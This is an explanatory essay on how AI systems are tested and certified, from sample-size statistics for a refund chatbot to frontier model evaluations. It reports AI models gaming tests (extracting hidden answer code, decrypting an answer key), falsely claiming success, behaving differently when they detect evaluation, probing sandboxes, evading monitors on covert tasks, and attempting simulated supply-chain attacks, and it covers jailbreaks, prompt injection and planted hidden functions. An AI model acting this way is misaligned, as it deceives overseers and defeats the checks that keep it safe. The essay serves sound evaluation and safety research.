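Finally, the assessor reports the failures and how serious each was. Suppose the chatbot answers 970 of 1,000 refund questions correctly. Of the 30 errors, 26 are wrong return dates, 3 are refusals of valid refunds and 1 is an unauthorised payment of 500 euros. The chatbot exceeds the 95% pass mark for correct answers, but it should not get the certificate, because a single unauthorised payment is enough to fail.

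The report should also give the number of tests. If the chatbot answers 970 of 1,000 questions correctly, its true accuracy is plausibly between about 96% and 98%. If it answers 194 of 200 correctly, its score is still 97%, but the range is about 94% to 99%, so the test doesn't establish that the chatbot is at least 95% accurate.

### How much a clean test can rule out

Suppose the chatbot handles 300 refund requests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For a failure rate of 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A chatbot with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to handle all 300 without a failure. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

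The same calculation works for any number of independent trials, n. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | About 6% | 60,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 100 |

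IMDA's minimum of 30–50 prompts for a narrow topic is enough to find common faults, but 50 answers without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but a firm that wants to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

If an AI application fails on 0.01% of prompts, a tester needs about 92,000 prompts to have a 99.99% chance of seeing at least one failure. Safeer Mohiuddin, co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, puts the number at about 10,000 in the AI Verify Foundation's report, and IMDA repeats this figure in a footnote. But 10,000 prompts would produce only one failure on average, and the chance of seeing at least one is about 63%.

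If a system has no failures in 300 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1%. One failure raises the bound to about 1.6%. A firm could avoid this by running new sets of 300 questions and reporting only a set with no failures. If the true failure rate is 1%, each set has about a 5% chance of having no failures, so a firm that runs 20 sets has about a 64% chance of getting at least one such set. The assessor should therefore report every run.

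### Why real use is different

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent. A tester might write 30 questions and have a language model reword each one ten times to get 300, but the chatbot may handle all ten versions of a question the same way. In the extreme case, the tester has only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 1%. Similarly, running the same question ten times shows how consistent the chatbot is but not how it handles other questions.

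The rule also assumes that the test questions are a random sample of what customers will ask, but customers' questions change when the shop adds a product, enters a new country or has a delivery strike. Real conversations can run to dozens of messages, while many tests consist of one question and one answer. A model may also behave better if it detects that it is being tested.

People who want to cheat cause the largest problem. Suppose a phrase always makes the chatbot pay an unauthorised refund, but only one customer in a million knows it. A random sample of 30,000 questions would probably not include it. If that customer posts it online, thousands of people could use it the next day. The failure rate would then be far above the bound, even though the chatbot had not changed.

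Testing with people who use the product more naturally can reduce the gap. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a NIST pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications for model testing, red teaming and field testing. NIST (2025) combined experts' judgements of the conversations with the testers' own impressions. Collecting both makes sense because a user may like a confident answer that an expert knows is wrong.

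### What AI Verify tests

AI Verify is a Singaporean testing framework and software toolkit that companies can use to test their own systems. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, runs it. The framework covers 11 principles, including transparency, safety, fairness and human oversight. The work is mostly process checks, in which the company states whether it has documents showing that it took a particular measure.

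AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023) is a sample report on an invented company's model for predicting whether borrowers will default. The company answered "yes" to 32 of the report's 85 process checks and "no" to 29, and marked the other 24 as not applicable.

Only three of the principles have technical tests. The explainability test ranks the factors that most affect the model's predictions, such as income or the size of the loan. The fairness test compares error rates between groups. The robustness test alters the input data and measures how much accuracy falls. In the sample, accuracy fell from 50% to 26%, and the report warns that the model may not be robust.

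The summary page of the sample AI Verify report shows "3 / 3" for "tests successfully run". This means only that the software completed all three tests, but a buyer in a hurry could easily think the system passed all three. The summary gives no overall pass or fail result, so an AI Verify report is closer to a set of findings than to a certificate.

The AI Verify Foundation offers Moonshot, a free tool that can run tests from IMDA's Starter Kit on products built on language models. The foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge in a test for data leaks, and Moonshot gives a grade from A to E. The user chooses how many prompts to run, so a buyer needs to know that number to interpret the grade.

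### What the Global AI Assurance Pilot found

In February 2025, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched a pilot to find out how outside testers examine real products. It matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications included a hospital's report summariser, an airport chatbot, a tool for screening job candidates and an assistant for investigating money laundering. Twelve were for internal users and five for the public. Nearly all were already in use, at least with a limited group, so the pilot included little testing before release.

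Accuracy was the most common concern. Testers rarely used public benchmarks, except to look for harmful content, because no benchmark could show whether an application answered correctly from one company's own documents. Thirteen of the 17 pairs had major difficulty finding or creating suitable test data. Confidentiality and security rules also kept some testers from getting the data, instructions or access they wanted.

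Most testers used language models as judges, usually after comparing the models' grades with those of human experts. The experts also had to choose the risks to test, label the data and interpret the results. AI Verify Foundation found that organisations underestimated how much of the experts' time this would take.

Many of the tests took 50–100 hours of work over two to four weeks. Deciding what to test took much of that time, so most testers ran only a few hundred cases, although two ran tens or hundreds of thousands. A few hundred trials without a failure can show, at best, that the failure rate is below about 1%. That rate may be acceptable for an internal search tool whose users check the answers, but not for a tool that tells patients whether they need urgent care.

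The pilot is good evidence that outside firms can test a wide range of products in a few weeks. But IMDA and the foundation chose not to ask for the test results, so the pilot doesn't show how many products passed or whether the tests prevented later failures. Participants asked for common standards on what to test and how, and for testers to be accredited.

### When the test itself is wrong

Mistakes in a test's questions or grading can affect its scores. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, an AI system writes fixes for 500 real software problems, and automated tests decide whether each fix works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, which The Decoder describes in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

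OpenAI chose problems that models found difficult, so the 59.4% with faults is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty problems are 16% of the total, even if the other 362 have no faults. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty tests lower a model's score and this contamination raises it, but the final score doesn't show the size of either effect.

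Scores on the benchmark also vary by chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, whom Sediqin and colleagues cite, examined 60,000 attempts and found that a model's score could differ by up to 6 percentage points depending on which run they counted. A firm could gain several points by submitting its best run.

Sediqin and colleagues, who work for the company Centific, looked at whether an agent's recorded passes deserve to be believed. They used 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional assignments, and tested five models. A pass had to clear four checks:

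- The benchmark's own grader gives a full pass again when rerun on the saved output.
- The answer can be traced to work the agent did or material it read, and was not copied or made up.
- The agent did not make a serious false claim about having completed the task.
- The result stays in the same band (pass, partial or fail) when the agent repeats the task five times.

The benchmark had recorded 84 passes on the 50 tasks that all five models repeated. Only 19 of those passes (22.6%) cleared all four checks. With so few passes, the plausible range for that share is 15% to 33%.

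The other 65 answers weren't necessarily wrong. Some failed the checks only because the agent did worse on other attempts, and a pass also failed if the researchers couldn't rerun the grader. But leaving out tasks whose graders they couldn't rerun raises the share of passes that cleared all four checks only to 25.7%. Only 34 of the 84 passes cleared the two checks that depend least on a language model's judgement, rerunning the grader and repeating the task. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, 76 of 180 passes (42.2%) cleared all four checks, and unstable results were the main reason for failure.

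The checks also have gaps. To test the check for made-up answers, the researchers planted correct answers in runs that had looked clean. The check caught 36 of 38 when the answer had no visible source, but only 2 of 45 when the agent's own code had written it. An agent could therefore hide a made-up answer by putting it in a program. Five repeats aren't always enough. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave unstable results on 25% of tasks in one round of tests and 46% in another, although the second round used only tasks from the first.

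These percentages come from difficult benchmark tasks and don't apply directly to a refund chatbot, but an assessor can use the same checks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 12 of them all five times, so one successful refund in a test is weak evidence that the next will succeed. On 97 tasks, confirmed false claims of success ranged from 17 for Claude Opus 5 to 55 for Sonnet, though about half of Sonnet's were milder exaggerations.

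## Testing a frontier model before release

Testers of frontier models concentrate on ways the models could cause serious harm, because they can't sample everything the models can be used for. Claude Opus 5.5, which the US developer Anthropic released on 22 September 2026, writes software, works on scientific problems and operates computers, and other companies build products on it. By contrast, a shop can tell an assessor what its refund chatbot is for, so the assessor knows which questions to sample.

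Testers try to answer four questions before a model's release. One is about the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves.

| Question | Method | Output | Decision it feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Question sets, long tasks, attacks on simulated networks, trials with experts | Scores and expert judgements, compared with a threshold | Which safeguards to add, and who gets access |
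| What does it tend to do unasked? | Simulated jobs in which it could misbehave | Share of runs with unwanted behaviour | Whether to retrain, monitor or postpone |
| Do its safeguards hold? | Deliberate attempts to get past them | Share of attacks that succeed, and how serious they are | How strict to make the filters |
| Are its weights and training secure and free of hidden functions? | Security reviews, records of training data, searches for planted behaviour | Mostly a written argument | Whether to trust the model at all, even inside the company |

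The developer runs most of these tests, makes the decisions in the last column and publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before the developer decides whether to release the model.

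### What the model can do

Developers compare test results with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they have said they will apply particular safeguards. Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which includes two for chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the slightly older Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

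Because testers can't ask volunteers to try making a weapon, they use substitutes, including automated tests of biological knowledge, trials with human participants, and red teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In its online summaries of its system cards, Anthropic (2026) says it is hard to be fully confident whether any model passes the CB-1 threshold, so it classifies its models conservatively. Anthropic responded to this doubt by releasing the model with extra safeguards, including filters that check conversations as they happen, whereas an inspector who was unsure about a boiler would probably keep it out of service.

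The finding on CB-2 depends heavily on expert judgement. Opus 5.5 scored about as well as Mythos 5.1 on Anthropic's evaluations, and the expert red teamers found that it had the same weaknesses. It struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on papers' abstracts, and made scientific errors that users without the relevant expertise did not notice. These weaknesses are evidence that the model can't replace experts, but it might still help experts, who could catch such errors.

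Although Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2, it restricted the model's help with biology research that could be used for good or harm. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic considers much less capable than Opus 5.5 in this area, has narrower restrictions. The capability tests therefore affected the safeguards even though both models are on the same side of both thresholds.

Another threshold is whether a model could replace Anthropic's researchers or greatly speed up their work, because AI progress might then become too fast to control. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on an internal test made from engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score 85%. It also checked whether AI had caused a lasting doubling in its pace of progress and didn't find one. Anthropic chose the problems, the 85% cutoff and the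 measure of progress, so a reader who would set the cutoff at 50% could reach a different conclusion from the same score.

### The UK's cyber tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models from several developers. Its cyber tests include 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, covering skills such as breaking codes and finding flaws in websites. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of expert-level tasks on average, compared with 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4.

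A model that can break into a single computer may still not know how to find its target in a network. AISI therefore also tests models on ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network, and a full attack takes 32 steps.

Finishing all 32 steps is much harder than completing any one of them. If a model had a 95% chance of completing each step and one failure ended the attempt, it would finish about 19% of the time (0.95³²). With a 98% chance at each step, it would finish about 52% of the time, so a small improvement in skill can greatly improve a model's results on the range.

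GPT-5.5 completed the range in 2 of 10 attempts. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* says that Claude Mythos completed it in 6 of 10 attempts in May 2026, up from 3 of 10, but cautions that these figures had not been confirmed against AISI's own publication. The intervals below are the usual exact 95% intervals and assume that the attempts were independent.

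| Attempts completed | Observed rate | Plausible range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 20% | 3% to 56% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |

These ranges overlap so much that the results alone don't establish that Mythos improved. If nine successes were divided at random between two sets of ten attempts, a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6 would occur about 37% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%, AISI would need about 42 attempts before the change and 42 after.

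Ten attempts are more useful for showing that a model can do something at all. One completed attack is enough to show that, as long as the model didn't cheat. Attackers can also try repeatedly, so even if the true success rate were only 7%, ten independent attempts would give an attacker about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

Failing all ten attempts would be much less informative, because the model could still have a success rate of up to about 26%. It might also do better with more computing time, since AISI has found that raising the usual limits changes how capable a model appears. Ruling out a dangerous ability therefore takes more attempts, with higher computing limits, than demonstrating it.

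Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes three sets of tests that the private evaluator ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. One consists of short, well-defined challenges, and another of attacks with several stages. The third is harder because the model attacks current commercial software and hardware in which nobody has planted a flaw.

OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities after the model broke out of a web browser's protections and took full control of a specially secured operating system. OpenAI did not need to know how often Astra would succeed to reach that conclusion. It then had to protect against criminal use of Astra and unauthorised actions by Astra itself.

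### What the model does unasked

Testers can't tell from a model's capabilities how often it will misbehave. To find out, they give it an ordinary job in which it could misbehave, without asking it to.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model works as a research assistant in the setting of an AI company, while testers look for signs that it sabotages research on AI safety. The AISI team chose this setting because sabotage there could undermine the work meant to keep later models safe. The testers also look for signs that the model recognises it is being tested, since this could make its good behaviour misleading.

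Anthropic tested whether Opus 5.5 would try to leave its sandbox, the closed-off computer environment in which an agent works. Another Claude model invented the test situations and tried to tempt it. Opus 5.5 attempted to cross a boundary in 1.5% of cases. Anthropic rated all of these attempts as low severity because the model only read information, stopped when it met a stronger barrier and reported what it had done. However, the testing model comes from the same family, so it may share some of Opus 5.5's blind spots and miss situations in which Opus 5.5 would behave worse.

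Anthropic also checks whether a model could carry out a hidden task, such as planting a secret way into a computer system, while doing its assigned job. An automated monitor almost always caught Opus 5.5 when it could read the model's reasoning, the text a model writes before it acts. When the monitor couldn't read the reasoning, Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time on one test. Anthropic's monitors read the reasoning in practice, so the first result is the relevant one today, but that would change if models began to reason in ways that monitors couldn't follow.

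Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning behaviour it did not intend, as "low". The rating was "very low" until August 2026. Anthropic raised it after models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, which made it less certain of its earlier judgement. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 had the best results of any model on Anthropic's main behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated situations. The rating got worse even as the scores improved because the incidents had given Anthropic reason to doubt how much it could learn from its tests.

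Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) defends the "low" rating with a long argument, not a measured probability. It argues, among other things, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the expected harm from known misbehaviour is low, and that severe unnoticed misbehaviour is very unlikely. If a reader rejects one claim, the others may still support the rating. AISI calls this kind of structured argument a safety case.

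The Opus 5.5 system card relies for its overall rating on a Risk Report that came out before the model, so Anthropic had to judge that the new model did not add enough risk to change that rating. Anthropic lists several ways its argument could be wrong, including that models might have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes and that their abilities might change suddenly as they grow.

### Two different answers about GPT-6 Astra

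On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's programs depend on, to reach those programs.

OpenAI's own simulation, by contrast, produced fewer serious flags for Astra than for Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software security company Socket, reports 34 for Astra in 54,218 tasks, or about one in every 1,600, and 73 for Sol. Astra's flagged actions included using a password-like credential it had found to read private messages and changing a program to get around a safeguard.

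Both results can be correct. OpenAI counted serious misbehaviour of any kind across a very large set of tasks, while AISI looked for one kind of attack in situations where the model could carry it out. Astra could behave better than Sol in most jobs and much worse in a few. Because AISI tested only those situations, its finding doesn't show how often Astra would attack anyone in real use.

AISI's result matters more for a release decision than its rarity in everyday work might suggest, because one successful attack on widely used software can affect thousands of companies. OpenAI's average is more useful to a customer who wants to know how often an employee will have to fix the model's mistakes. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

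### Whether the safeguards hold

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, then add filters that can block what gets through. Testers attack the model alone and with the filters in place. A jailbreak is an attack that gets the model to help with something its developer forbids.

Without the additional filters, Opus 5.5 refused harmful requests less often than its recent predecessors. Anthropic gave it 61 forbidden requests related to hacking, ten times each, and it refused 81.0% of the time, compared with 88.5% for Mythos 5.1. When it had control of a computer, it refused 79.5% of 112 harmful tasks. That leaves about a fifth of the harmful requests in each test for the filters to catch.

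Anthropic temporarily gave its cyber filters a wider safety margin against jailbreaks because of Opus 5.5's capabilities. The filters therefore block more legitimate work, and Anthropic is trying to reduce those mistakes. It has found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, but how reassuring this is depends on how hard the testers tried. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, against the best-defended systems.

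Agents also need protection against prompt injection, such as instructions hidden in a web page or an email. Because attackers can keep trying, one benchmark measures how often they succeed within 15 attempts. The rate was 1.0% for Opus 5.5 and 7.1% for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, compared with 83.2% for the previous Haiku.

The 7.1% is an average, and the rate varies widely between uses. Attackers succeeded against Haiku 5.5 in 0.2% of coding cases but 24.4% of cases in which it operated a computer through the screen. For a company that wants Haiku to fill in web forms, the relevant figure is 24.4%.

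Filters that run on the developer's servers can't protect a model whose weights anyone can download. The developer can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. AISI tested this on downloadable models that work with proteins and found that it was effective, but that the effect might not last if someone trains the model further. The results of a test on release day can therefore become out of date even if the developer does nothing.

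### Whether the model has been stolen, altered or given a hidden function

Thieves who copy a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters. Testers can look for weak points in the developer's computer systems, and the results help the developer decide how closely to restrict access. Anthropic's Risk Report covers the security of its weights and reviews of changes to its code. Companies have good reason not to publish the details, so outsiders have to take much of the work on trust.

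Hidden functions are harder to find than signs of theft. Some activate only when the model receives a trigger phrase. Others are hidden loyalties, which make the model favour someone's interests, for example by giving worse advice to that person's competitors. A hidden loyalty may have no single trigger for testers to look for, and each biased answer may look like an ordinary mistake.

An outsider could plant such behaviour by slipping material into the training data. Work by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that this may be easier than researchers had thought. An employee could also plant it.

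Researchers can measure how well a detection method works by planting the problem themselves. In an auditing game, one team prepares models with and without a hidden behaviour, and another team tries to tell them apart. Because the first team knows which models have the behaviour, the researchers can count missed cases and false alarms. AISI has used such a game to compare ten methods for detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test.

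A method's detection rate and false-alarm rate matter a great deal when hidden functions are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of 1,000 models have a hidden function, and that a method detects 80% of them but also flags 5% of clean models. It would flag about 58 models, and only 8 of them would have a hidden function. Of the 942 or so that passed, 2 would have one, so a pass would reduce the chance of a hidden function from 1% to about 0.2%.

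Nobody knows the real figures for frontier models. An auditing game may also make a method look more effective than it is, because people who want to keep a function secret could hide it better than researchers do. Testers therefore need to check the model's internals and training records as well.

Anthropic concludes in its Risk Report that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low. This is a judgement about the company's own people and procedures as well as its models. If the developer had planted a loyalty in a model, its own tests would be nearly worthless as evidence, and an outside assessor would need access to the training records.

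### Which findings had outside checks

METR, a non-profit evaluator, tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks before its release (METR, 2026). One was a version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about abstract arguments. METR wanted to know whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development.

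METR had access to the model for 10 business days and was not paid. It wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. Anthropic reports that METR's findings were "consistent" with its own conclusion about the AI research threshold. But METR states that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds and did not assess whether the model is aligned.

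| Anthropic's finding on Opus 5.5 | Outside involvement |
|---|---|
| Has not crossed the AI research threshold | METR tested relevant abilities but did not rule on the threshold |
| Has not reached CB-2 | Expert red teamers, whom Anthropic's summary does not name |
| Misalignment risk is low | Outside METR's assessment |
| Attackers succeed within 15 attempts in 1.0% of prompt injection cases | The security company Gray Swan, AISI and a US government centre created the benchmark |

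Anthropic also names Frontier Design as an external evaluator of the model. None of this is an outside decision on whether to release it. A benchmark that outsiders created makes it harder for a developer to choose easy questions, but someone outside the company still has to run the test to check the score.

### Why no body certifies a frontier model as safe

Certification needs requirements that an assessor can check, but no agreed set exists for judging whether a frontier model is safe. Anthropic uses thresholds such as CB-1 and CB-2, which cover chemical and biological weapons, while OpenAI has its own levels. Developers can also change their thresholds, and Anthropic's Risk Report updates the company's thresholds for AI research and for new chemical and biological weapons. A company may have good reasons for such a change, but a certifier can't offer much assurance if the company it examines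 can change the standard.

An assessor would also struggle to write the scope statement. A certificate for the hospital's triage assistant can name one hospital, one group of patients and a nurse who reviews every suggestion. Millions of people will use Opus 5.5, with different tools, instructions and levels of access. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results provide much evidence about settings other than those tested.

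NPR found no common standards for how outside evaluators should deal with the companies they assess or what their reports must include. Leading developers pledged at the White House in September 2026 to work with outside evaluators, but the pledge is voluntary. An evaluator that issued a safety certificate now would have to choose the requirements, the tests and the acceptable level of risk itself, then defend those choices after the first serious accident.

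Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group for evaluators, still told NPR that the test results are among the best evidence available about the safety of AI models. Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current systems don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. These findings concern particular risks at a particular time, and an assessor could probably certify some equally narrow claims. For example, an assessor might certify that a named build of Opus 5.5, with named filters, resisted a fixed set of prompt injection attacks in at least 99% of cases. A company choosing an agent to read its email could use that certificate, but the certificate would not be evidence about the risk from biological weapons.

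## How far a passed test can be trusted

A buyer wants to know how a system that passed its tests will behave in use, when real money or patients are involved. Test results are a weaker guide to this when samples are small or questions are faulty, but an assessor can reduce both problems by running more tests and checking the questions. Some doubt would remain even if the test were very large and had no faulty questions.

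### The scoring rule can change the result

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

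GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software, and the estimate of its time horizon depended mostly on how METR counted the attempts in which it cheated.

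| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The estimates differ so much because they count cheating differently. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. Excluding the tasks it cheated on gives 60%, but from only five tasks.

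Counting a cheating attempt as a failure ignores the chance that the model could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it didn't show, although someone worried about hacking may care only that the model reached its goal. Leaving such attempts out avoids both mistakes, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, because other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That conclusion may well be right, but it is based on evidence other than those figures, some of which the developer supplied.

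The choice of rule matters most when the pass mark lies between the estimates. All three estimates are above 10 hours, but only one is above 100. An assessor should set the rule and the pass mark in advance, and also publish the results under the other rules. Two assessors using the same rule could still get different results if they word the instructions differently, because METR believes the wording affects how often a model cheats.

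### Models can often tell a test from real use

Researchers measure evaluation awareness by asking a model directly, reading what it writes before it acts, or examining its internal activity. The three methods can give very different results.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Its collection has 413 records from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. The questions included whether a slightly wrong answer would harm anyone in the real world. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

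This measures what a model can recognise when asked. Li and colleagues treat it as an upper limit on what the model would notice unprompted, provided that it answers honestly. Nobody has tested whether it does. The score also depends on where the real conversations came from. All the models judged Claude's conversations to be more like real use than those of GPT or Gemini models, and a different mixture could change the models' ranking.

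The newest figures on how often models mention, unprompted, that they are being evaluated come from a study of six models by OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. The models did so in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). They also did so in 4.6% to 23.5% of comparable cases from real use, so some of these remarks are false alarms.

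Other tests produce much lower rates. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models showed awareness in fewer than 5% of cases under every condition. An assessor therefore can't apply a rate from one test to another.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six models whose weights anyone can download. In each model, they found a pattern of internal activity that helped separate test questions from ordinary conversations. But on questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that the model recognised the test. The strength of the internal pattern barely predicted which answers did show such signs.

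These were fairly small models, and the pattern may partly reflect the format of test questions. But Anthropic reports similar evidence from a much more capable model. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes rates of evaluation awareness as significant and "not always verbalized". A transcript that doesn't mention a test is therefore weak evidence that the model did not recognise one.

Models can quickly become better at recognizing tests, so this year's model may recognize a test that last year's did not. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

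### What models do when they recognise a test

A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes the result. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes adding one line to a task that tempted models to cheat. The line said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With this line added, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

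Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10% of attempts across a set of such traps, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task with flaws it could exploit, and peralice thinks it lies and exaggerates about as much as Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 may have scored low because it is better at spotting traps, not because it is more honest. The experiment took only a couple of days, and its author calls the results very tentative.

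OpenAI found the opposite effect. Hsu and Arnesen tested whether models obey warnings, then looked at similar situations in anonymised records from OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test than in the records, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. What the models inferred about the test's purpose may explain the gap. When they correctly inferred that it was about obeying warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they inferred that it was about resisting prompt injection, they succeeded 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they treated the warning as an attack. According to Infobae, Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only roughly match tests with real cases.

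Researchers can also suppress the internal activity associated with recognising a test and see what changes. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this made Opus 4.6 modestly more willing to help with misuse but had little effect on most other behaviour. Anthropic concluded that the model might help with misuse more often in real use than in tests. It also offered a more reassuring explanation, that the model may spot misuse partly by wondering whether a request is a test, in which case it would do the same with real users.

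Recognizing that it is being tested can also raise a model's score on tests of ability. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which Opus 4.6, after failing to find an answer by searching the web, inferred that it was being evaluated, identified the benchmark and decrypted the answer key. This worked on only 2 of 1,266 problems, and the model tried it without success on another 16.

Evaluation awareness doesn't distort every test, but when it does, the score can be too high or too low. An assessor who can't tell whether or how the score was distorted may have to withhold judgement. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model for this reason.

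Better scores can be a reason for concern. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, which somewhat reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehavior. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

OpenAI now combines fixed tests with monitoring of real use and with AI agents that search for failures. Fixed tests make it easy to compare models, but they cover only known problems and are the easiest for a model to recognise as tests. The agents can find rare failures, but according to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), they don't show how often those failures happen in use. Tests based on real conversations are more convincing, but a model may still notice that it is being tested if the simulated tools give inconsistent replies.

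A refund chatbot is easier to test under realistic conditions, because testers can pose as customers, place real orders and ask for refunds through the shop's website. The chatbot would see the same messages and tools as on any other day, so it would have few signs that it was being tested. Testers cannot use this method to check how a system responds to a request to help make a biological weapon.

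### How recognition weakens a pass

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 systems (5%) are unsound, and that a test fails 80% of the unsound systems and passes 95% of the sound ones. Then 100 unsound systems and 9,025 sound ones pass, so a system that passes has a 100 in 9,125 chance of being unsound, or about 1.1%.

Now suppose that unsound systems often recognise the test and behave well during it, so the test fails only 20% of them. Then 400 unsound systems pass, along with the same 9,025 sound ones. The chance that a passing system is unsound is 400 in 9,425, or about 4.2%. That is only slightly below the buyer's starting estimate of 5%, so the test has been almost useless.

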